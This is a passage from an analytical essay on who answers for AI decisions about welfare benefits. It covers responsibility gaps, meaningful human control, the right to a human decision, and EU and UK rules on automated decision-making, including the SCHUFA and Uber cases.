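The claim that nobody had enough control overlooks the director, who decided to use the system. Although she could not have foreseen that the system would refuse Petrie, she could have foreseen that a system which keeps changing would wrongly refuse some people for reasons no one had tested. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say much the same of a manager who puts a car on public roads knowing nobody can adequately predict its behaviour.

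Matthias anticipated part of this reply. He says that even if 97 per cent of lifts work almost perfectly, errors are still possible, so the figure doesn't help decide who is responsible for one. He is right about individual errors, but a person who accepts a known error rate on other people's behalf can answer for that decision. Petrie could ask the director whether officials made fewer mistakes, whether she checked the figures for people with fluctuating conditions, and why the appeal took so long.

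If the director has good answers to all of these, she may have done nothing wrong. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, think this is acceptable. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everybody took reasonable precautions, and society keeps building them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that the comparison assumes what is in dispute, because it isn't yet clear what reasonable care with AI is. They also worry that engineers would end up setting the standard for everybody else.

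Sparrow has a different objection to blaming whoever deploys the machine. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts that some shells will miss, and answers for them. Sparrow argues that a weapon choosing its own targets is different from one that misses, and that the more it really chooses, the less fair it is to blame the officer. This may be true of the weapons he imagines, which have something like beliefs and values of their own. Software that scores benefit claims is much closer to artillery. An AI agent that chooses its own steps toward a broad goal would fall in between, and whoever deploys it has more reason to limit what it can do.

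Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest a "blank check", in which a person of high enough standing accepts responsibility for whatever the robots do. A minister could do the same for the benefits AI. Because she would have volunteered, holding her responsible would avoid much of the unfairness that troubles Sparrow. But the arrangement would be worth little to Petrie unless the minister stood to lose something when the system failed.

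The agency can also answer for the refusal as an organisation, by explaining it, paying compensation and changing its software, even if none of its staff is to blame. Public accountability requires only an obligation to explain and the possibility of consequences, so an organisation can be accountable even though it can't feel shame. The lack of shame still matters to anyone who thinks that blame should hurt.

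A few writers would blame the machine. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes the assumption that nobody could punish a robot. Sparrow answers that a machine we could truly punish would have to suffer in a way that moved us, and we would owe it an apology if we found out it was innocent. An army that built such machines to spare its soldiers would have to worry about the machines as well.

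The replies narrow the responsibility gap that Matthias described but don't close it. Sometimes no individual will deserve blame for an AI error, as can happen with human institutions, but people can still have a duty to explain the error, compensate for any harm and prevent similar errors.

### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want designers to prevent the gaps by keeping AI under "meaningful human control". The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 and note that it still has no universally accepted definition. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use a two-condition version that Santoni de Sio developed with Jeroen van den Hoven.

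The first condition is tracking, which requires the whole system, including its staff, rules and software, to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts. The benefit law exists to support people who can't manage everyday tasks. A system that marks Petrie down for missing appointments that wouldn't have helped her is not responding to that purpose, so it fails this condition even if it works exactly as programmed.

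The second condition is tracing. For each relevant action of the system, at least one person involved in designing or using it must understand what the system can and can't do. The same person must also know that others may rightly hold her responsible, and be able to fulfil that role. The condition isn't met if a contractor's engineers understand the software but the official who signs the letters doesn't.

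Neither condition requires a human in the loop. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci allow that a self-driving car might be under meaningful control with nobody supervising it, if it drives in a dedicated lane with machine-readable signs and predictable traffic. A person at the wheel, meanwhile, may not be enough for meaningful control. In 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the law treated the operator on board as the one in control because she could have intervened. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would also examine Uber's decision to test unready technology on public roads and the state authorities' wish to attract technology companies.

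This approach requires someone to understand the system's limits and answer for using it anyway, which is manageable, whereas foreseeing every output is impossible. But its key terms are vague, so people can disagree about whose reasons are relevant and how much understanding is enough. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci present it as an outline that needs further work. Before the system went live, an agency applying the approach would have to write down who was expected to know what.

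### When the overseer takes the blame

An institution that fears having nobody to blame may be tempted to find someone. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several high-profile accidents involving automated systems, and the news coverage of them. She found that responsibility can fall on a person who had little control over what the system did. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains that a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, by letting the nearest human operator take the blame.

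Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, describes "quasi-automation", in which a person is formally part of the decision but does little more than rubber-stamp the machine's output. One of his examples is border police who search passengers that software has selected based on their travel records. He cites an estimate that a European border guard has on average 12 seconds to judge whether a traveller is legitimate. Wagner thinks an officer would be very unlikely to ignore the software's suggestion, yet the officer is personally liable for a wrongful search. He found no framework for holding the software's developers liable.

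Wagner proposes seven signs for telling real oversight from quasi-automation: how much time, support and liability the person has, how well qualified she is, whether she must adapt to the system or it serves her, whether she has all the relevant information, and whether she has the authority to change the result and regularly does so. Wagner treats heavy liability as a warning that the person may be there mainly to take the blame, though we might expect it to show that she is really in charge.

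By these standards, the official who signs 300 refusals a day is in a poor position, because in a seven-and-a-half-hour day she has only 90 seconds for each. If Petrie's lawyer asks who refused the claim, the agency can produce her signature, and the people who set her quota and bought the software avoid blame.

The last of Wagner's signs is ambiguous. An official who rarely overrules the AI may be approving its decisions without properly checking them, or the AI may rarely be wrong. To tell which, the agency needs to know how often she overrules the AI when it makes a mistake.

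Wagner also objects to "binary liability", the assumption that either the human or the machine must be at fault. He prefers aviation's approach, where European rules call for a "just culture". Front-line staff do not face punishment for mistakes in keeping with their training and experience, only for gross negligence, and courts increasingly look at the organisation. Under this approach, the official could report, without risking her job, that she has no time to read the files, which would help the next claimant more than disciplining her would.

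### The gaps that Danaher would welcome

Danaher thinks that we should sometimes leave a responsibility gap open, whereas everyone discussed so far has tried to close it or explain it away. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which two obligations conflict and the chooser must fail to meet one of them. For example, a doctor who can save only one of two patients may choose well and still feel that she has wronged the other.

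The official who can fund either Petrie's powered chair or a young man's training course, but not both, is in a milder version of this position. Danaher says that people cope with such choices by persuading themselves that there was no real conflict, passing the choice to someone else, or accepting the burden and whatever blame follows. Passing the choice on often just moves the distress. Facebook's content moderators, for example, spare users from seeing traumatic material by looking at it themselves.

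A machine could make a tragic choice in an official's place without feeling distress. But the official is spared only if nobody blames her for what the machine chose, so the relief depends on leaving the responsibility gap open. Danaher accepts such delegation only if the choice is really tragic, the machine is reliable, and people do not delegate so often that they lose the ability to make moral decisions.

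The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegating a decision doesn't reduce one's responsibility for it. Hospital managers who let a machine divide a budget are as responsible as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher answers that someone who sends a dispute to a good arbitrator may be blameless whatever the arbitrator decides. He adds that people shouldn't face blame for tragic choices in the first place.

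Danaher has more trouble with "agency laundering", a term Alan Rubel and colleagues use for hiding one's responsibility behind a machine. Their example is Facebook, which pointed to the complexity of its algorithms when it emerged that its system had facilitated antisemitic advertisements. Danaher suggests that institutions openly discuss whether a choice is tragic before delegating it, and that insurance funds could compensate people for unexpected harm.

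The best reply to Danaher is that the official shouldn't feel guilty, but someone still has to check that Danaher's conditions hold. Petrie can't tell whether she lost a tragic choice or lost through a software error unless someone explains how the machine weighed the claims, yet Danaher thinks an opaque system may sometimes be better precisely because it hides the trade-offs. Somebody also has to keep testing whether the machine is reliable, which is the forward-looking kind of responsibility he hopes to release people from. And the choice was tragic only because a person set a budget that covered one grant. Danaher gives a good reason to excuse people from blame for some outcomes, but a much weaker one to excuse them from explaining and supervising the machine's decisions.

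### Whether solving responsibility would be enough

Suppose the agency fixes all of this. It appoints an official who understands the AI, has the power and time to correct it, explains refusals to claimants in person, and loses her bonus if she ignores a known fault. It also compensates Petrie for her flat.

Having an official answer for an AI system's decisions would not establish that its outcomes are equal to those of human caseworkers. The official could do this impeccably even if the system wrongly refused twice as many people as caseworkers did. It also would not change the decisions' legal effect, though honest explanations from the official would bring the procedure closer to that of human decisions.

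Having a person answer for the decision would do the most for moral standing. Petrie complained that no one had dealt with her, and now she can question that person and, if need be, resent them. That may be more than she would have had under the old system, in which an overworked caseworker applied guidance that nobody could explain. For an AI decision to count as equivalent, Petrie must be at least as able to get an answer as she was when officials decided. Equivalence can't require that there be no responsibility gap, because many human decisions would fail that test.

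Some critics think something is missing when a machine judges a person, even if the judgement is right and a human is accountable for it.

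## Dignity and the right to a human decision

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) argues that a decision by the benefits AI could be an injustice even if the AI never made a mistake and an official answered for every refusal. She defends a right to a human decision, a right to have a person make, or at least review, certain decisions about oneself.

Her main argument runs:

1. Some decisions affect a person's fundamental interests, especially life and liberty.
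2. Anyone facing such a decision deserves recognition respect, which requires a moral agent to "bear the moral weight" of it.
3. An AI cannot bear that weight.
4. So leaving such a decision to an AI wrongs the person, even if the AI is unbiased and human experts would have reached the same result.

The philosopher Stephen Darwall uses the term "recognition respect" for the respect owed to anyone simply as a person, whatever their merits. A judge owes it even to a defendant she thinks behaved appallingly. Susienka thinks the judge shows this respect by personally endorsing the sentence for this particular man, understanding what it will do to his life, and telling him. The decision should weigh on her even when it is right. A clerk who reads out a computer's sentence does none of this, even if he would take the blame for an error.

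Susienka grants that AI systems pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but says they lack self-consciousness, emotions and a human body, and don't share the vulnerability that makes compassion possible. A human judge knows that she too could fall ill or lose someone.

Susienka draws on two earlier arguments. Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, holds that people who try to build ethics into machines misunderstand what ethics is. In a passage she quotes, he writes that an ethical claim gets some of its force from "the life history of the person who is making it". For example, we might accept hard advice about grief from a widow but resent it from someone who had lost nobody.

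The other argument comes from a 2015 paper by Purves, Jenkins and Strawser. As Susienka reports it, they think moral judgement requires at least one of several abilities: adjusting one's principles and verdicts on cases until they fit together, perceiving facts as moral considerations, moral imagination, or having moral experiences with a particular felt quality. They hold that no machine could have any of these, even in principle. The first ability now seems the weakest reason to exclude machines, since a chatbot can revise a principle when given a counterexample, at least in what it writes. Whether a chatbot feels anything is much harder to settle. Susienka's argument depends mostly on feeling, because something that feels nothing can't be troubled by a sentence it passes.

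### Tasioulas on judges and cancer tests

In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, Tasioulas (2022) also wants people to keep the final say over some decisions. He objects to a habit he sees among computer scientists and economists of treating ethics as satisfying as many preferences as possible. He proposes instead an ethics with many separate values, in which procedures matter as well as results and taking part in decisions is valuable in itself.

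Tasioulas gives the example of bail, which some advocates of algorithms treat as a forecast of whether the accused will abscond or reoffend. He points out that the gravity of the charge and the effect of detention on the accused's dependants also matter. If there is no single best way to balance these considerations, two judges who decide differently may both be reasonable, and some of the inconsistency that algorithms would remove is not error.

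Tasioulas thinks the procedure can matter even when there is one correct answer. A patient being tested for cancer mainly wants an accurate diagnosis and may not care whether a person or a machine provides it. But a robot judge, even a less biased one, appears to sacrifice "the ideal of reciprocity among fellow citizens". He says little about what this ideal involves, but presumably part of it is that a human judge lives under the same law she applies to the defendant and could one day be a defendant herself.

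### What the people who delegate lose

Susienka's second argument concerns the judges, officials and citizens who hand decisions over to AI. A judge who has to impose a penalty on the person in front of her must keep asking whether the penalty is a good one. Susienka mentions juries that refuse to convict and people who refused to obey the Fugitive Slave Act, the American law on returning escaped slaves. An AI that applied that Act accurately would have sent people back to slavery without anyone having to look at them.

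She also draws on the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought that democracy breaks down when citizens lose their sense of "effective responsibility" for their society. If software infers people's wishes from their data and acts for them, she expects them to feel less responsible for what their community does.

Susienka offers no measurements to support this prediction. It is plausible for courts, where judges have long shaped the law case by case, but less so for a benefits office whose staff have 90 seconds per file and no say over the rules. The damage would also come from a general practice of delegating, and Susienka accepts that a single delegated decision may do much less harm.

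### Is "dignity" too vague?

Susienka describes both losses as harms to human dignity, a word that some ethicists would rather avoid. Rueda, Ausín and colleagues (2025), in *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*, observe that the EU's AI Act uses the word six times without defining it. They separate status dignity, which depends on rank, manners or merit, from intrinsic dignity, which every human being has and cannot lose, so it is unclear how an AI could threaten it. They also complain that writers have used dignity both to defend and to oppose care robots for elderly people. They say the word often stands in for a more concrete worry, such as discrimination or a loss of autonomy, and that people would argue better if they named that worry.

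In a reply, *Dignity, properly used, could be a useful construct in AI ethics*, Lamberton, Ruster and colleagues (2025) agree that the word "dignity" is used sloppily but want to keep it. They ask writers to specify which kind of dignity they mean, and whether they are discussing what designers do to show respect or what users experience. They compare dignity to socioeconomic status. Income, education and occupation all contribute to status, but none can replace it, just as autonomy or fairness alone can't replace dignity. They also cite surveys that measure whether people feel respected.

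Such a survey would be useful to a benefits agency, but it couldn't settle the dispute with Susienka. Even if claimants gave a courteous chatbot excellent scores, she would say that it had only seemed to recognise them.

Tamez and Symons, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary* (2026), think intrinsic dignity is irrelevant to the question of what technology changes. AI can, however, affect social dignity, the standing that comes with a role. Judges, for example, get much of their social dignity from the reasons they give, and could lose it if opaque software supplied their rulings. This gives judges a reason to worry, but it doesn't show that defendants have grounds for complaint.

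Susienka's argument survives most of this criticism. She accepts that people usually regard dignity as inviolable, and objects to treatment that fails to take it seriously. Rueda and colleagues accept that such treatment is probably what people mean when they talk of violating dignity. She could also drop the word "dignity" and argue that when someone's liberty or health is at stake, the decision should be made by somebody who can understand what it means for them.

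### Ninety seconds of recognition

An official who signs 300 refusals a day can't bear the moral weight of refusing Joan Petrie. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, makes a similar point about welfare offices and criminal courts, where a powerful stranger may rank people hurriedly, air their flaws in public, or dislike them. He suggests it is plausible that an impersonal machine would often protect their dignity better, but gives no data on how claimants feel.

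Susienka can answer that hurried officials wrong people too, and that the agency should hire more officials. This is consistent with her argument, which says that recognition requires a human decider but not that every human decider provides it. But it means that the right to a human decision would, by itself, give Petrie only an official who is able to recognise her. Petrie might reasonably find it more insulting to be ignored by an official who could have paid attention to her than to be processed by software that couldn't.

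To get what Susienka wants, claimants would need a right to some of the official's time. If each claim took half an hour, an official could decide 15 a day instead of 300, and the agency would need 20 officials to do the work of one. A government might decide this was worth paying for in criminal courts but not in benefits offices.

### Preferring the machine

If the AI makes fewer mistakes than officials, requiring officials to decide means that some claimants wrongly lose their benefit. Knowing that a person took the decision seriously would be little comfort to them.

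Susienka supposes that the AI decides as well as human experts and concludes that something is still missing. This shows that delegation has a moral downside but not how serious it is, so her argument doesn't settle whether to delegate. She accepts that an AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and that someone whose group has suffered biased treatment in the courts might prefer an AI judge. She doesn't think we should stop people from having one.

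If a defendant may choose the AI judge, as the second concession allows, the AI's decision presumably doesn't wrong him, and the conclusion should be that delegation wrongs only people who haven't agreed to it. Her argument about judges and citizens has no such exception, because judges would lose the practice of judging even if every defendant chose the AI.

Tasioulas's cancer example suggests another limit. Susienka groups doctors with judges, but a patient who wants to know whether a lump is malignant mostly needs the right answer. Recognition matters more when somebody has to tell her the result and help her decide about treatment. Petrie's claim is closer to the diagnosis because it also has a right answer. The case for a human decider is much stronger in sentencing, where a judge has to choose a punishment and condemn someone.

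### Judging people by statistics

Susienka also objects that an AI draws its conclusions from data about other people, so a defendant gets "a report about people like me" when he deserves a judgement about his own case. In her view, probability "tells us nothing about any individual case".

Judging people by their resemblance to others is not in itself disrespectful. A patient who learns that nine in ten people with her test results recover has learned something about her own prospects. Experienced doctors and judges also rely on generalisations, and much of a doctor's experience is knowledge of what happened to earlier patients. Huq points out that a machine can also receive evidence about the individual, and that a human can rely on statistics.

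Huq offers a more careful version of the objection, using an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop displays a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue now because it usually is. A friend walks past and believes it because she sees it. Both are probably right, but if the screen had been another colour, only the friend would have noticed.

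Huq thinks this difference matters when the state blames someone for a past act. If courts punished people based on statistics about their group, the threat of punishment wouldn't deter anyone, because they would face it whatever they did. He thinks the difference matters much less for predictions, which were most of what governments used machine learning for when he wrote.

It does matter for Petrie, because her claim depends on whether she has recovered. An AI that treats her seven months without an appointment as a sign of recovery is like the owner of the laptop, since it would reach the same conclusion even if she had not recovered. An AI that relies on a recent medical examination is more like the friend. Petrie is therefore objecting to the evidence, and she could object in the same way to an official who relied on it.

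### Beyond judges and doctors

Susienka's argument is strongest where the decision-maker already has duties to the particular person, as a doctor has to her patients and a judge to the defendants in her court. Its implications for a caseworker who has never met Petrie are less clear. But one of Susienka's examples is a patient denied coverage for a life-saving treatment, and patients seldom meet whoever decides that. She also thinks citizens have duties to one another, and a benefits official acts on their behalf. So the argument probably covers a refusal that could lead to Petrie losing her home.

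The argument would be hard to extend to a bank that turns down a credit card application, because the bank has no comparable duty of care and the applicant's life doesn't depend on the card. Mortgages and jobs fall somewhere in between. Susienka leaves the public to deliberate over which decisions should be protected, and expects them to be those about liberty, health and relationships. If she is right, an AI's decision in a protected area could match a human one in outcome, procedure and legal effect and still lack equal moral standing.

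Her argument leaves room for AI advice, because it requires a person to endorse the decision but not to work it out unaided. A judge could read an AI's proposed sentence, think about the defendant, and adopt the sentence as her own. Susienka doubts that this would protect people in practice, because judges would feel pressure to go along with the software and would rarely override it. Researchers can test whether judges behave this way.

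### Huq's case against the right

Susienka lists Huq among the advocates of a right to a human decision, but Huq rejects the right. He first argues that, because people shape every AI decision in advance, the right is meaningful only if it requires a person to step in after the machine has assessed the individual. He then considers four possible kinds of justification for it.

Huq thinks the evidence usually shows that machines are more accurate than people at tasks both can do. He cites a study of domestic violence cases in which a forecasting tool could have cut repeat offending among released defendants from 20 to 10 per cent. Both machines and people can make errors that fall unfairly on some groups, and Huq would deal with that problem separately.

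The interests of the person affected provide a better justification. He discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. No one discovered the mistake until "one conscientious human being," in the words of the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, looked into it. It seems obvious that everyone in Taylor's position should be able to reach such a person.

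Huq replies that this counts only the errors that reviewers correct. Undeserving applicants, whom he calls "Elizabeth Taylors", will appeal as well, and reviewers can't always tell them apart from deserving ones. Suppose an AI refuses 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrongly, and everyone appeals to officials who judge nine cases in ten correctly. The officials would approve 45 of the 50 deserving claimants, but they would also approve 95 of the 950 people whom the AI had rightly refused, so errors would rise from 50 to 100.

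The arithmetic is correct, but it gives all errors equal weight. In this example, human review prevents 45 wrongful refusals but adds 95 wrongful grants. That is worthwhile if leaving a disabled person without money is more than about twice as bad as paying someone who doesn't qualify. Criminal courts make a similar choice when they acquit some guilty people to avoid convicting the innocent. Huq is right that wrongful grants have costs, since the money could have gone to somebody in need. But a legislature could know all this and still choose to allow appeals.

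Huq would prefer to correct the system, by improving its data or adding the factor it missed. That would help future claimants more than a series of individual appeals, but it wouldn't get Petrie her flat back. Huq says that an error doesn't by itself establish that anyone was wronged, and that the important question is whether the system was flawed. Petrie could accept this view of blame and still want somebody to correct the refusal she received.

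Another justification is that the state should give reasons for its decisions. Huq notes that it often doesn't, for instance when police stop someone in the street or the Supreme Court declines to hear a case. He adds that designers build their reasons into the software in advance. Those reasons may explain why the agency uses a certain rule, but not why Petrie scored 10.

The last group of justifications concerns society as a whole. Human deciders can slow the state down, keep the law open to revision, and guard against blind trust in machines. Huq takes these benefits seriously and thinks keeping a human role in lethal drone strikes might stop their use from growing rapidly. But he doubts that these benefits can be secured by scattered individuals each deciding whether to exercise a right. This is also a fair challenge to Susienka's worry about citizens losing responsibility. Regular audits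 and votes in parliament might do more to keep people involved than having a person sign each refusal, although legislators would miss what judges learn from meeting the people they sentence.

### A right to a better machine

Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual performance standards. It should also comply with norms of due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves the details for later work.

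This right would suit Petrie's complaint about an AI whose wrongful refusals fall mostly on people with fluctuating conditions. She wouldn't need to show that a human would have done better, but she would need error figures for thousands of other people. Only the agency has those figures, so the right would be of little use unless the agency had to publish them.

Huq also accepts some limits on machines, which he thinks are unsuitable where there isn't enough historical data, where nobody can measure what they are supposed to predict, and, for now, where a decision has an ethical component. He and Susienka would therefore both keep many courtroom decisions for people. They disagree more about benefits, and about whether the limits are permanent. Huq's limits could change as the technology improves, while Susienka says that even if an AI could bear the moral weight of a decision, we would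 still have to ask whether to give that decision to something outside our relationships with one another.

In *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese finds Huq persuasive and expects public opinion to move toward Huq's view. People who wait years for a hearing might welcome an automated one. Coglianese points to eBay's automated tool for settling disputes between buyers and sellers, which apparently works so well that its users are more inclined to return to the site than people who never had a dispute. He thinks society may one day call for a right to machine decisions where those are better than human ones.

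The eBay example shows that people don't always want a human to decide, but it doesn't show much about welfare or prison. A dissatisfied eBay customer can shop elsewhere, whereas Petrie can't claim her benefit from another government.

In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) already argues for what Coglianese predicts. Lobel wants the law to recognise a right to demand AI, and a duty to use it, where it outperforms people. A claimant with such a right could complain if an agency gave her claim to a human official.

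In *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026), Jeremias Adams-Prassl reaches a more sweeping conclusion than Huq about the right as it exists in Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. He considers its proposed purposes, from accuracy to the protection of dignity, and finds that it has "failed on all counts". He would replace a general right to a human in the loop with human involvement "before, after, and above the loop". At Petrie's agency, this might mean that disabled people help design the scoring, claimants can contest a refusal, and a regulator can suspend the system.

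Susienka could agree that the right has failed so far, because her argument is about what people deserve. But anyone who wants to turn her argument into law has to explain why a new right would do better.

### Appeal, opting out and exclusion

*The right to human decision*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, distinguishes three forms of this right. People might contest an AI's decision before a human reviewer, opt out of AI decisions and have a human decide instead, or exclude machines entirely from certain kinds of decision. The paper reports that the African Union, China, the European Union and the United States, among others, have endorsed some right of this kind, and that the proposals have received relatively little public attention.

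With a right of appeal, the AI decides first and a person reconsiders. This is probably the cheapest form, since only some claimants would use it, and a quick appeal might have saved Petrie's flat. But Huq's objections apply most strongly to this form. Reviewers add errors of their own, and he expects richer and better-informed people to appeal more often. For Susienka, an appeal involves a person late, but a reviewer who reconsiders the whole claim and tells Petrie the result could still bear the weight of the decision.

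Opting out gives claimants a human decision-maker from the start. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) describes appeals as "voice" and opting out as "exit", the economist Albert Hirschman's terms for complaining to an organisation and leaving it. Opting out fits the argument from recognition best, because claimants who want a human can have one and the others can choose the AI. But the choice has to be real. If the AI decides in a day and an official takes eight months, a claimant who can't pay her rent will pick the AI whatever she thinks about recognition.

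A ban on machine decisions takes away people's choice between a human and a machine. If individuals may waive their right to a human decision, the ban is difficult to justify by what they deserve, so the case for it has to rest on what judges and citizens lose, or on the reciprocity that Tasioulas describes. That case is strongest for criminal sentences, which courts pass in the name of the whole community. It is weak for a benefit that depends on a points score, where a ban would harm more people as machines became more accurate.

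Whichever form a government chooses, it has to be able to tell a human decision from an AI decision. According to the conference paper, the line is already unclear, and hybrid decisions will blur it further. Suppose Petrie appeals, and the reviewer has a second AI summarise her file and draft the reply, which he signs after 90 seconds. This would satisfy a law that required only a human reviewer.

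## What the law requires of human oversight

The laws of the European Union and the United Kingdom require more than a reviewer's signature. The EU's AI Act lists what the person overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to do. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions in which no person plays a real part. The UK kept a copy of the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten the rule on automated decisions. Since 5 February 2026, the UK rule has allowed by default many decisions that the EU rule forbids.

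### What an overseer must be able to do

The AI Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. These include software that public authorities use to judge who qualifies for essential benefits, so the Act would cover Joan Petrie's claim if she lived in an EU country. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

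1. understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions or behaves unexpectedly;
2. stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. halt it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

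To help Petrie, an official would have to know that the software handles fluctuating conditions badly and notice that it had counted her seven months without an appointment against her. The official would also need the power to give her 13 points instead of 10.

Article 14 requires the official to be able to do these things, but she doesn't have to do them in every case. An agency could probably send out most refusals unread and still comply, as long as somebody was watching the system and could step in. The article is stricter about software that identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can waive this for police and border authorities where they consider it disproportionate.

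The article assumes that an overseer who understands the software and knows about automation bias can resist that bias. Experiments can test this assumption.

Article 26 requires the deployer, here the benefits agency, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The agency must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell claimants that it uses such a system to make or assist decisions about them. If the system seems to pose a risk, the agency must suspend it and alert the regulator. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that nobody has said who the overseer should be, and that companies often pick someone already on staff. The Act also doesn't limit how many files an overseer may handle in a day, though an agency that gave one overseer 300 would struggle to show that she had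 the necessary support.

Under Article 86, Petrie could demand a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the AI's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. She might then learn that she lost the points because of the gap in her appointments. The right covers decisions that officials base on a high-risk system's output as well as fully automated ones, so the agency couldn't avoid it by adding a reviewer. But Article 86 entitles her only to an explanation, and she would have to use some other procedure to get the refusal overturned.

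The duties in Articles 14 and 26 were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published an amendment to the Act that postponed them (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as the benefits AI and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026). The delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to set out how companies can comply. Until the duties begin, anyone in the EU who objects to an automated decision has to rely mostly on the GDPR.

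### When a score is a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It allows such decisions in three situations:

- they are necessary for a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

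An organisation that relies on a contract or consent to let software decide alone must at least allow the person to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as Petrie's medical report, software may decide alone only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

The article doesn't define "decision", so the Court of Justice of the European Union had to settle the meaning in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the banks made the decisions.

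The court disagreed in December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low enough score led to a refusal almost every time. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would lack protection, because the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, wouldn't have to. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person affected objects.

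SCHUFA's score was a prediction under the European Commission's definitions, because it estimated how likely somebody was to repay, but the court looked at what the score led to. If a contractor's software gave Petrie 10 points and officials almost always adopted its scores, the score could legally count as the decision, even with an official's name on the letter. An official who weighed the score against a medical report and a phone call, and often departed from it, would probably be making the decision herself. The court didn't specify how heavily someone must rely on a score before it counts as the decision.

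In February 2025, the court ruled on another case, in which a phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce her result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough.

The amendments of July 2026 did not change Article 22, since they covered only the AI Act and the EU's rules on aviation and machinery. In a separate bill of November 2025, the Commission had proposed rewording the article to make clear that a company may rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*, a commentary on the British rules of 2026, notes that the EU had not loosened its restrictions as Britain had.

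### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

In the SCHUFA case, one company scored the applicant and a separate bank refused her. A group of drivers sued Uber in Amsterdam, where it has its European headquarters, after it closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber had both assessed the drivers and acted on the assessments, and it said its own staff had made the decisions.

Uber argued that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour. It said a specialist team in Kraków then investigated, and two team members had to agree before the company closed an account. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this defence and found that the decisions were not solely automated.

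The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding in April 2023. It held that Uber had not shown that the team's involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber had not given the drivers a hearing or explained how well qualified the reviewers were. Since the decisions counted as automated, Uber owed the drivers information about the logic behind them.

The first court was satisfied that people had taken part, while the appeal court expected Uber to prove what they had contributed. The appeal court's approach is more sensible, because Uber could see what had happened in Kraków and the drivers couldn't. It also means that adding reviewers isn't enough, since two people who both defer to the software provide no more of a check than one.

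A later case against Uber was simpler. After complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022, the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 in August 2026. Uber's system had automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Drivers with persistently low ratings lost their accounts permanently. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention". The decisions were significant because a driver with a blocked account can't earn anything through Uber.

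Uber has appealed, and there is no final judgment. According to *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026), the company says that people are now involved in these decisions and that drivers can challenge them. If a court examines the new arrangement, it will have to look at what those people actually do, as the Court of Appeal did with the team in Kraków.

### Britain reverses the default

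British law now makes a similar distinction. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, gives the example of a hospital system that sorts incoming patients by predicted risk. If the hospital treats patients in that order without meaningful human involvement, the system is making automated decisions about them.

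Article 22C permits such decisions if the organisation provides four safeguards. It must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention, and contest the result. The regulator describes this as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

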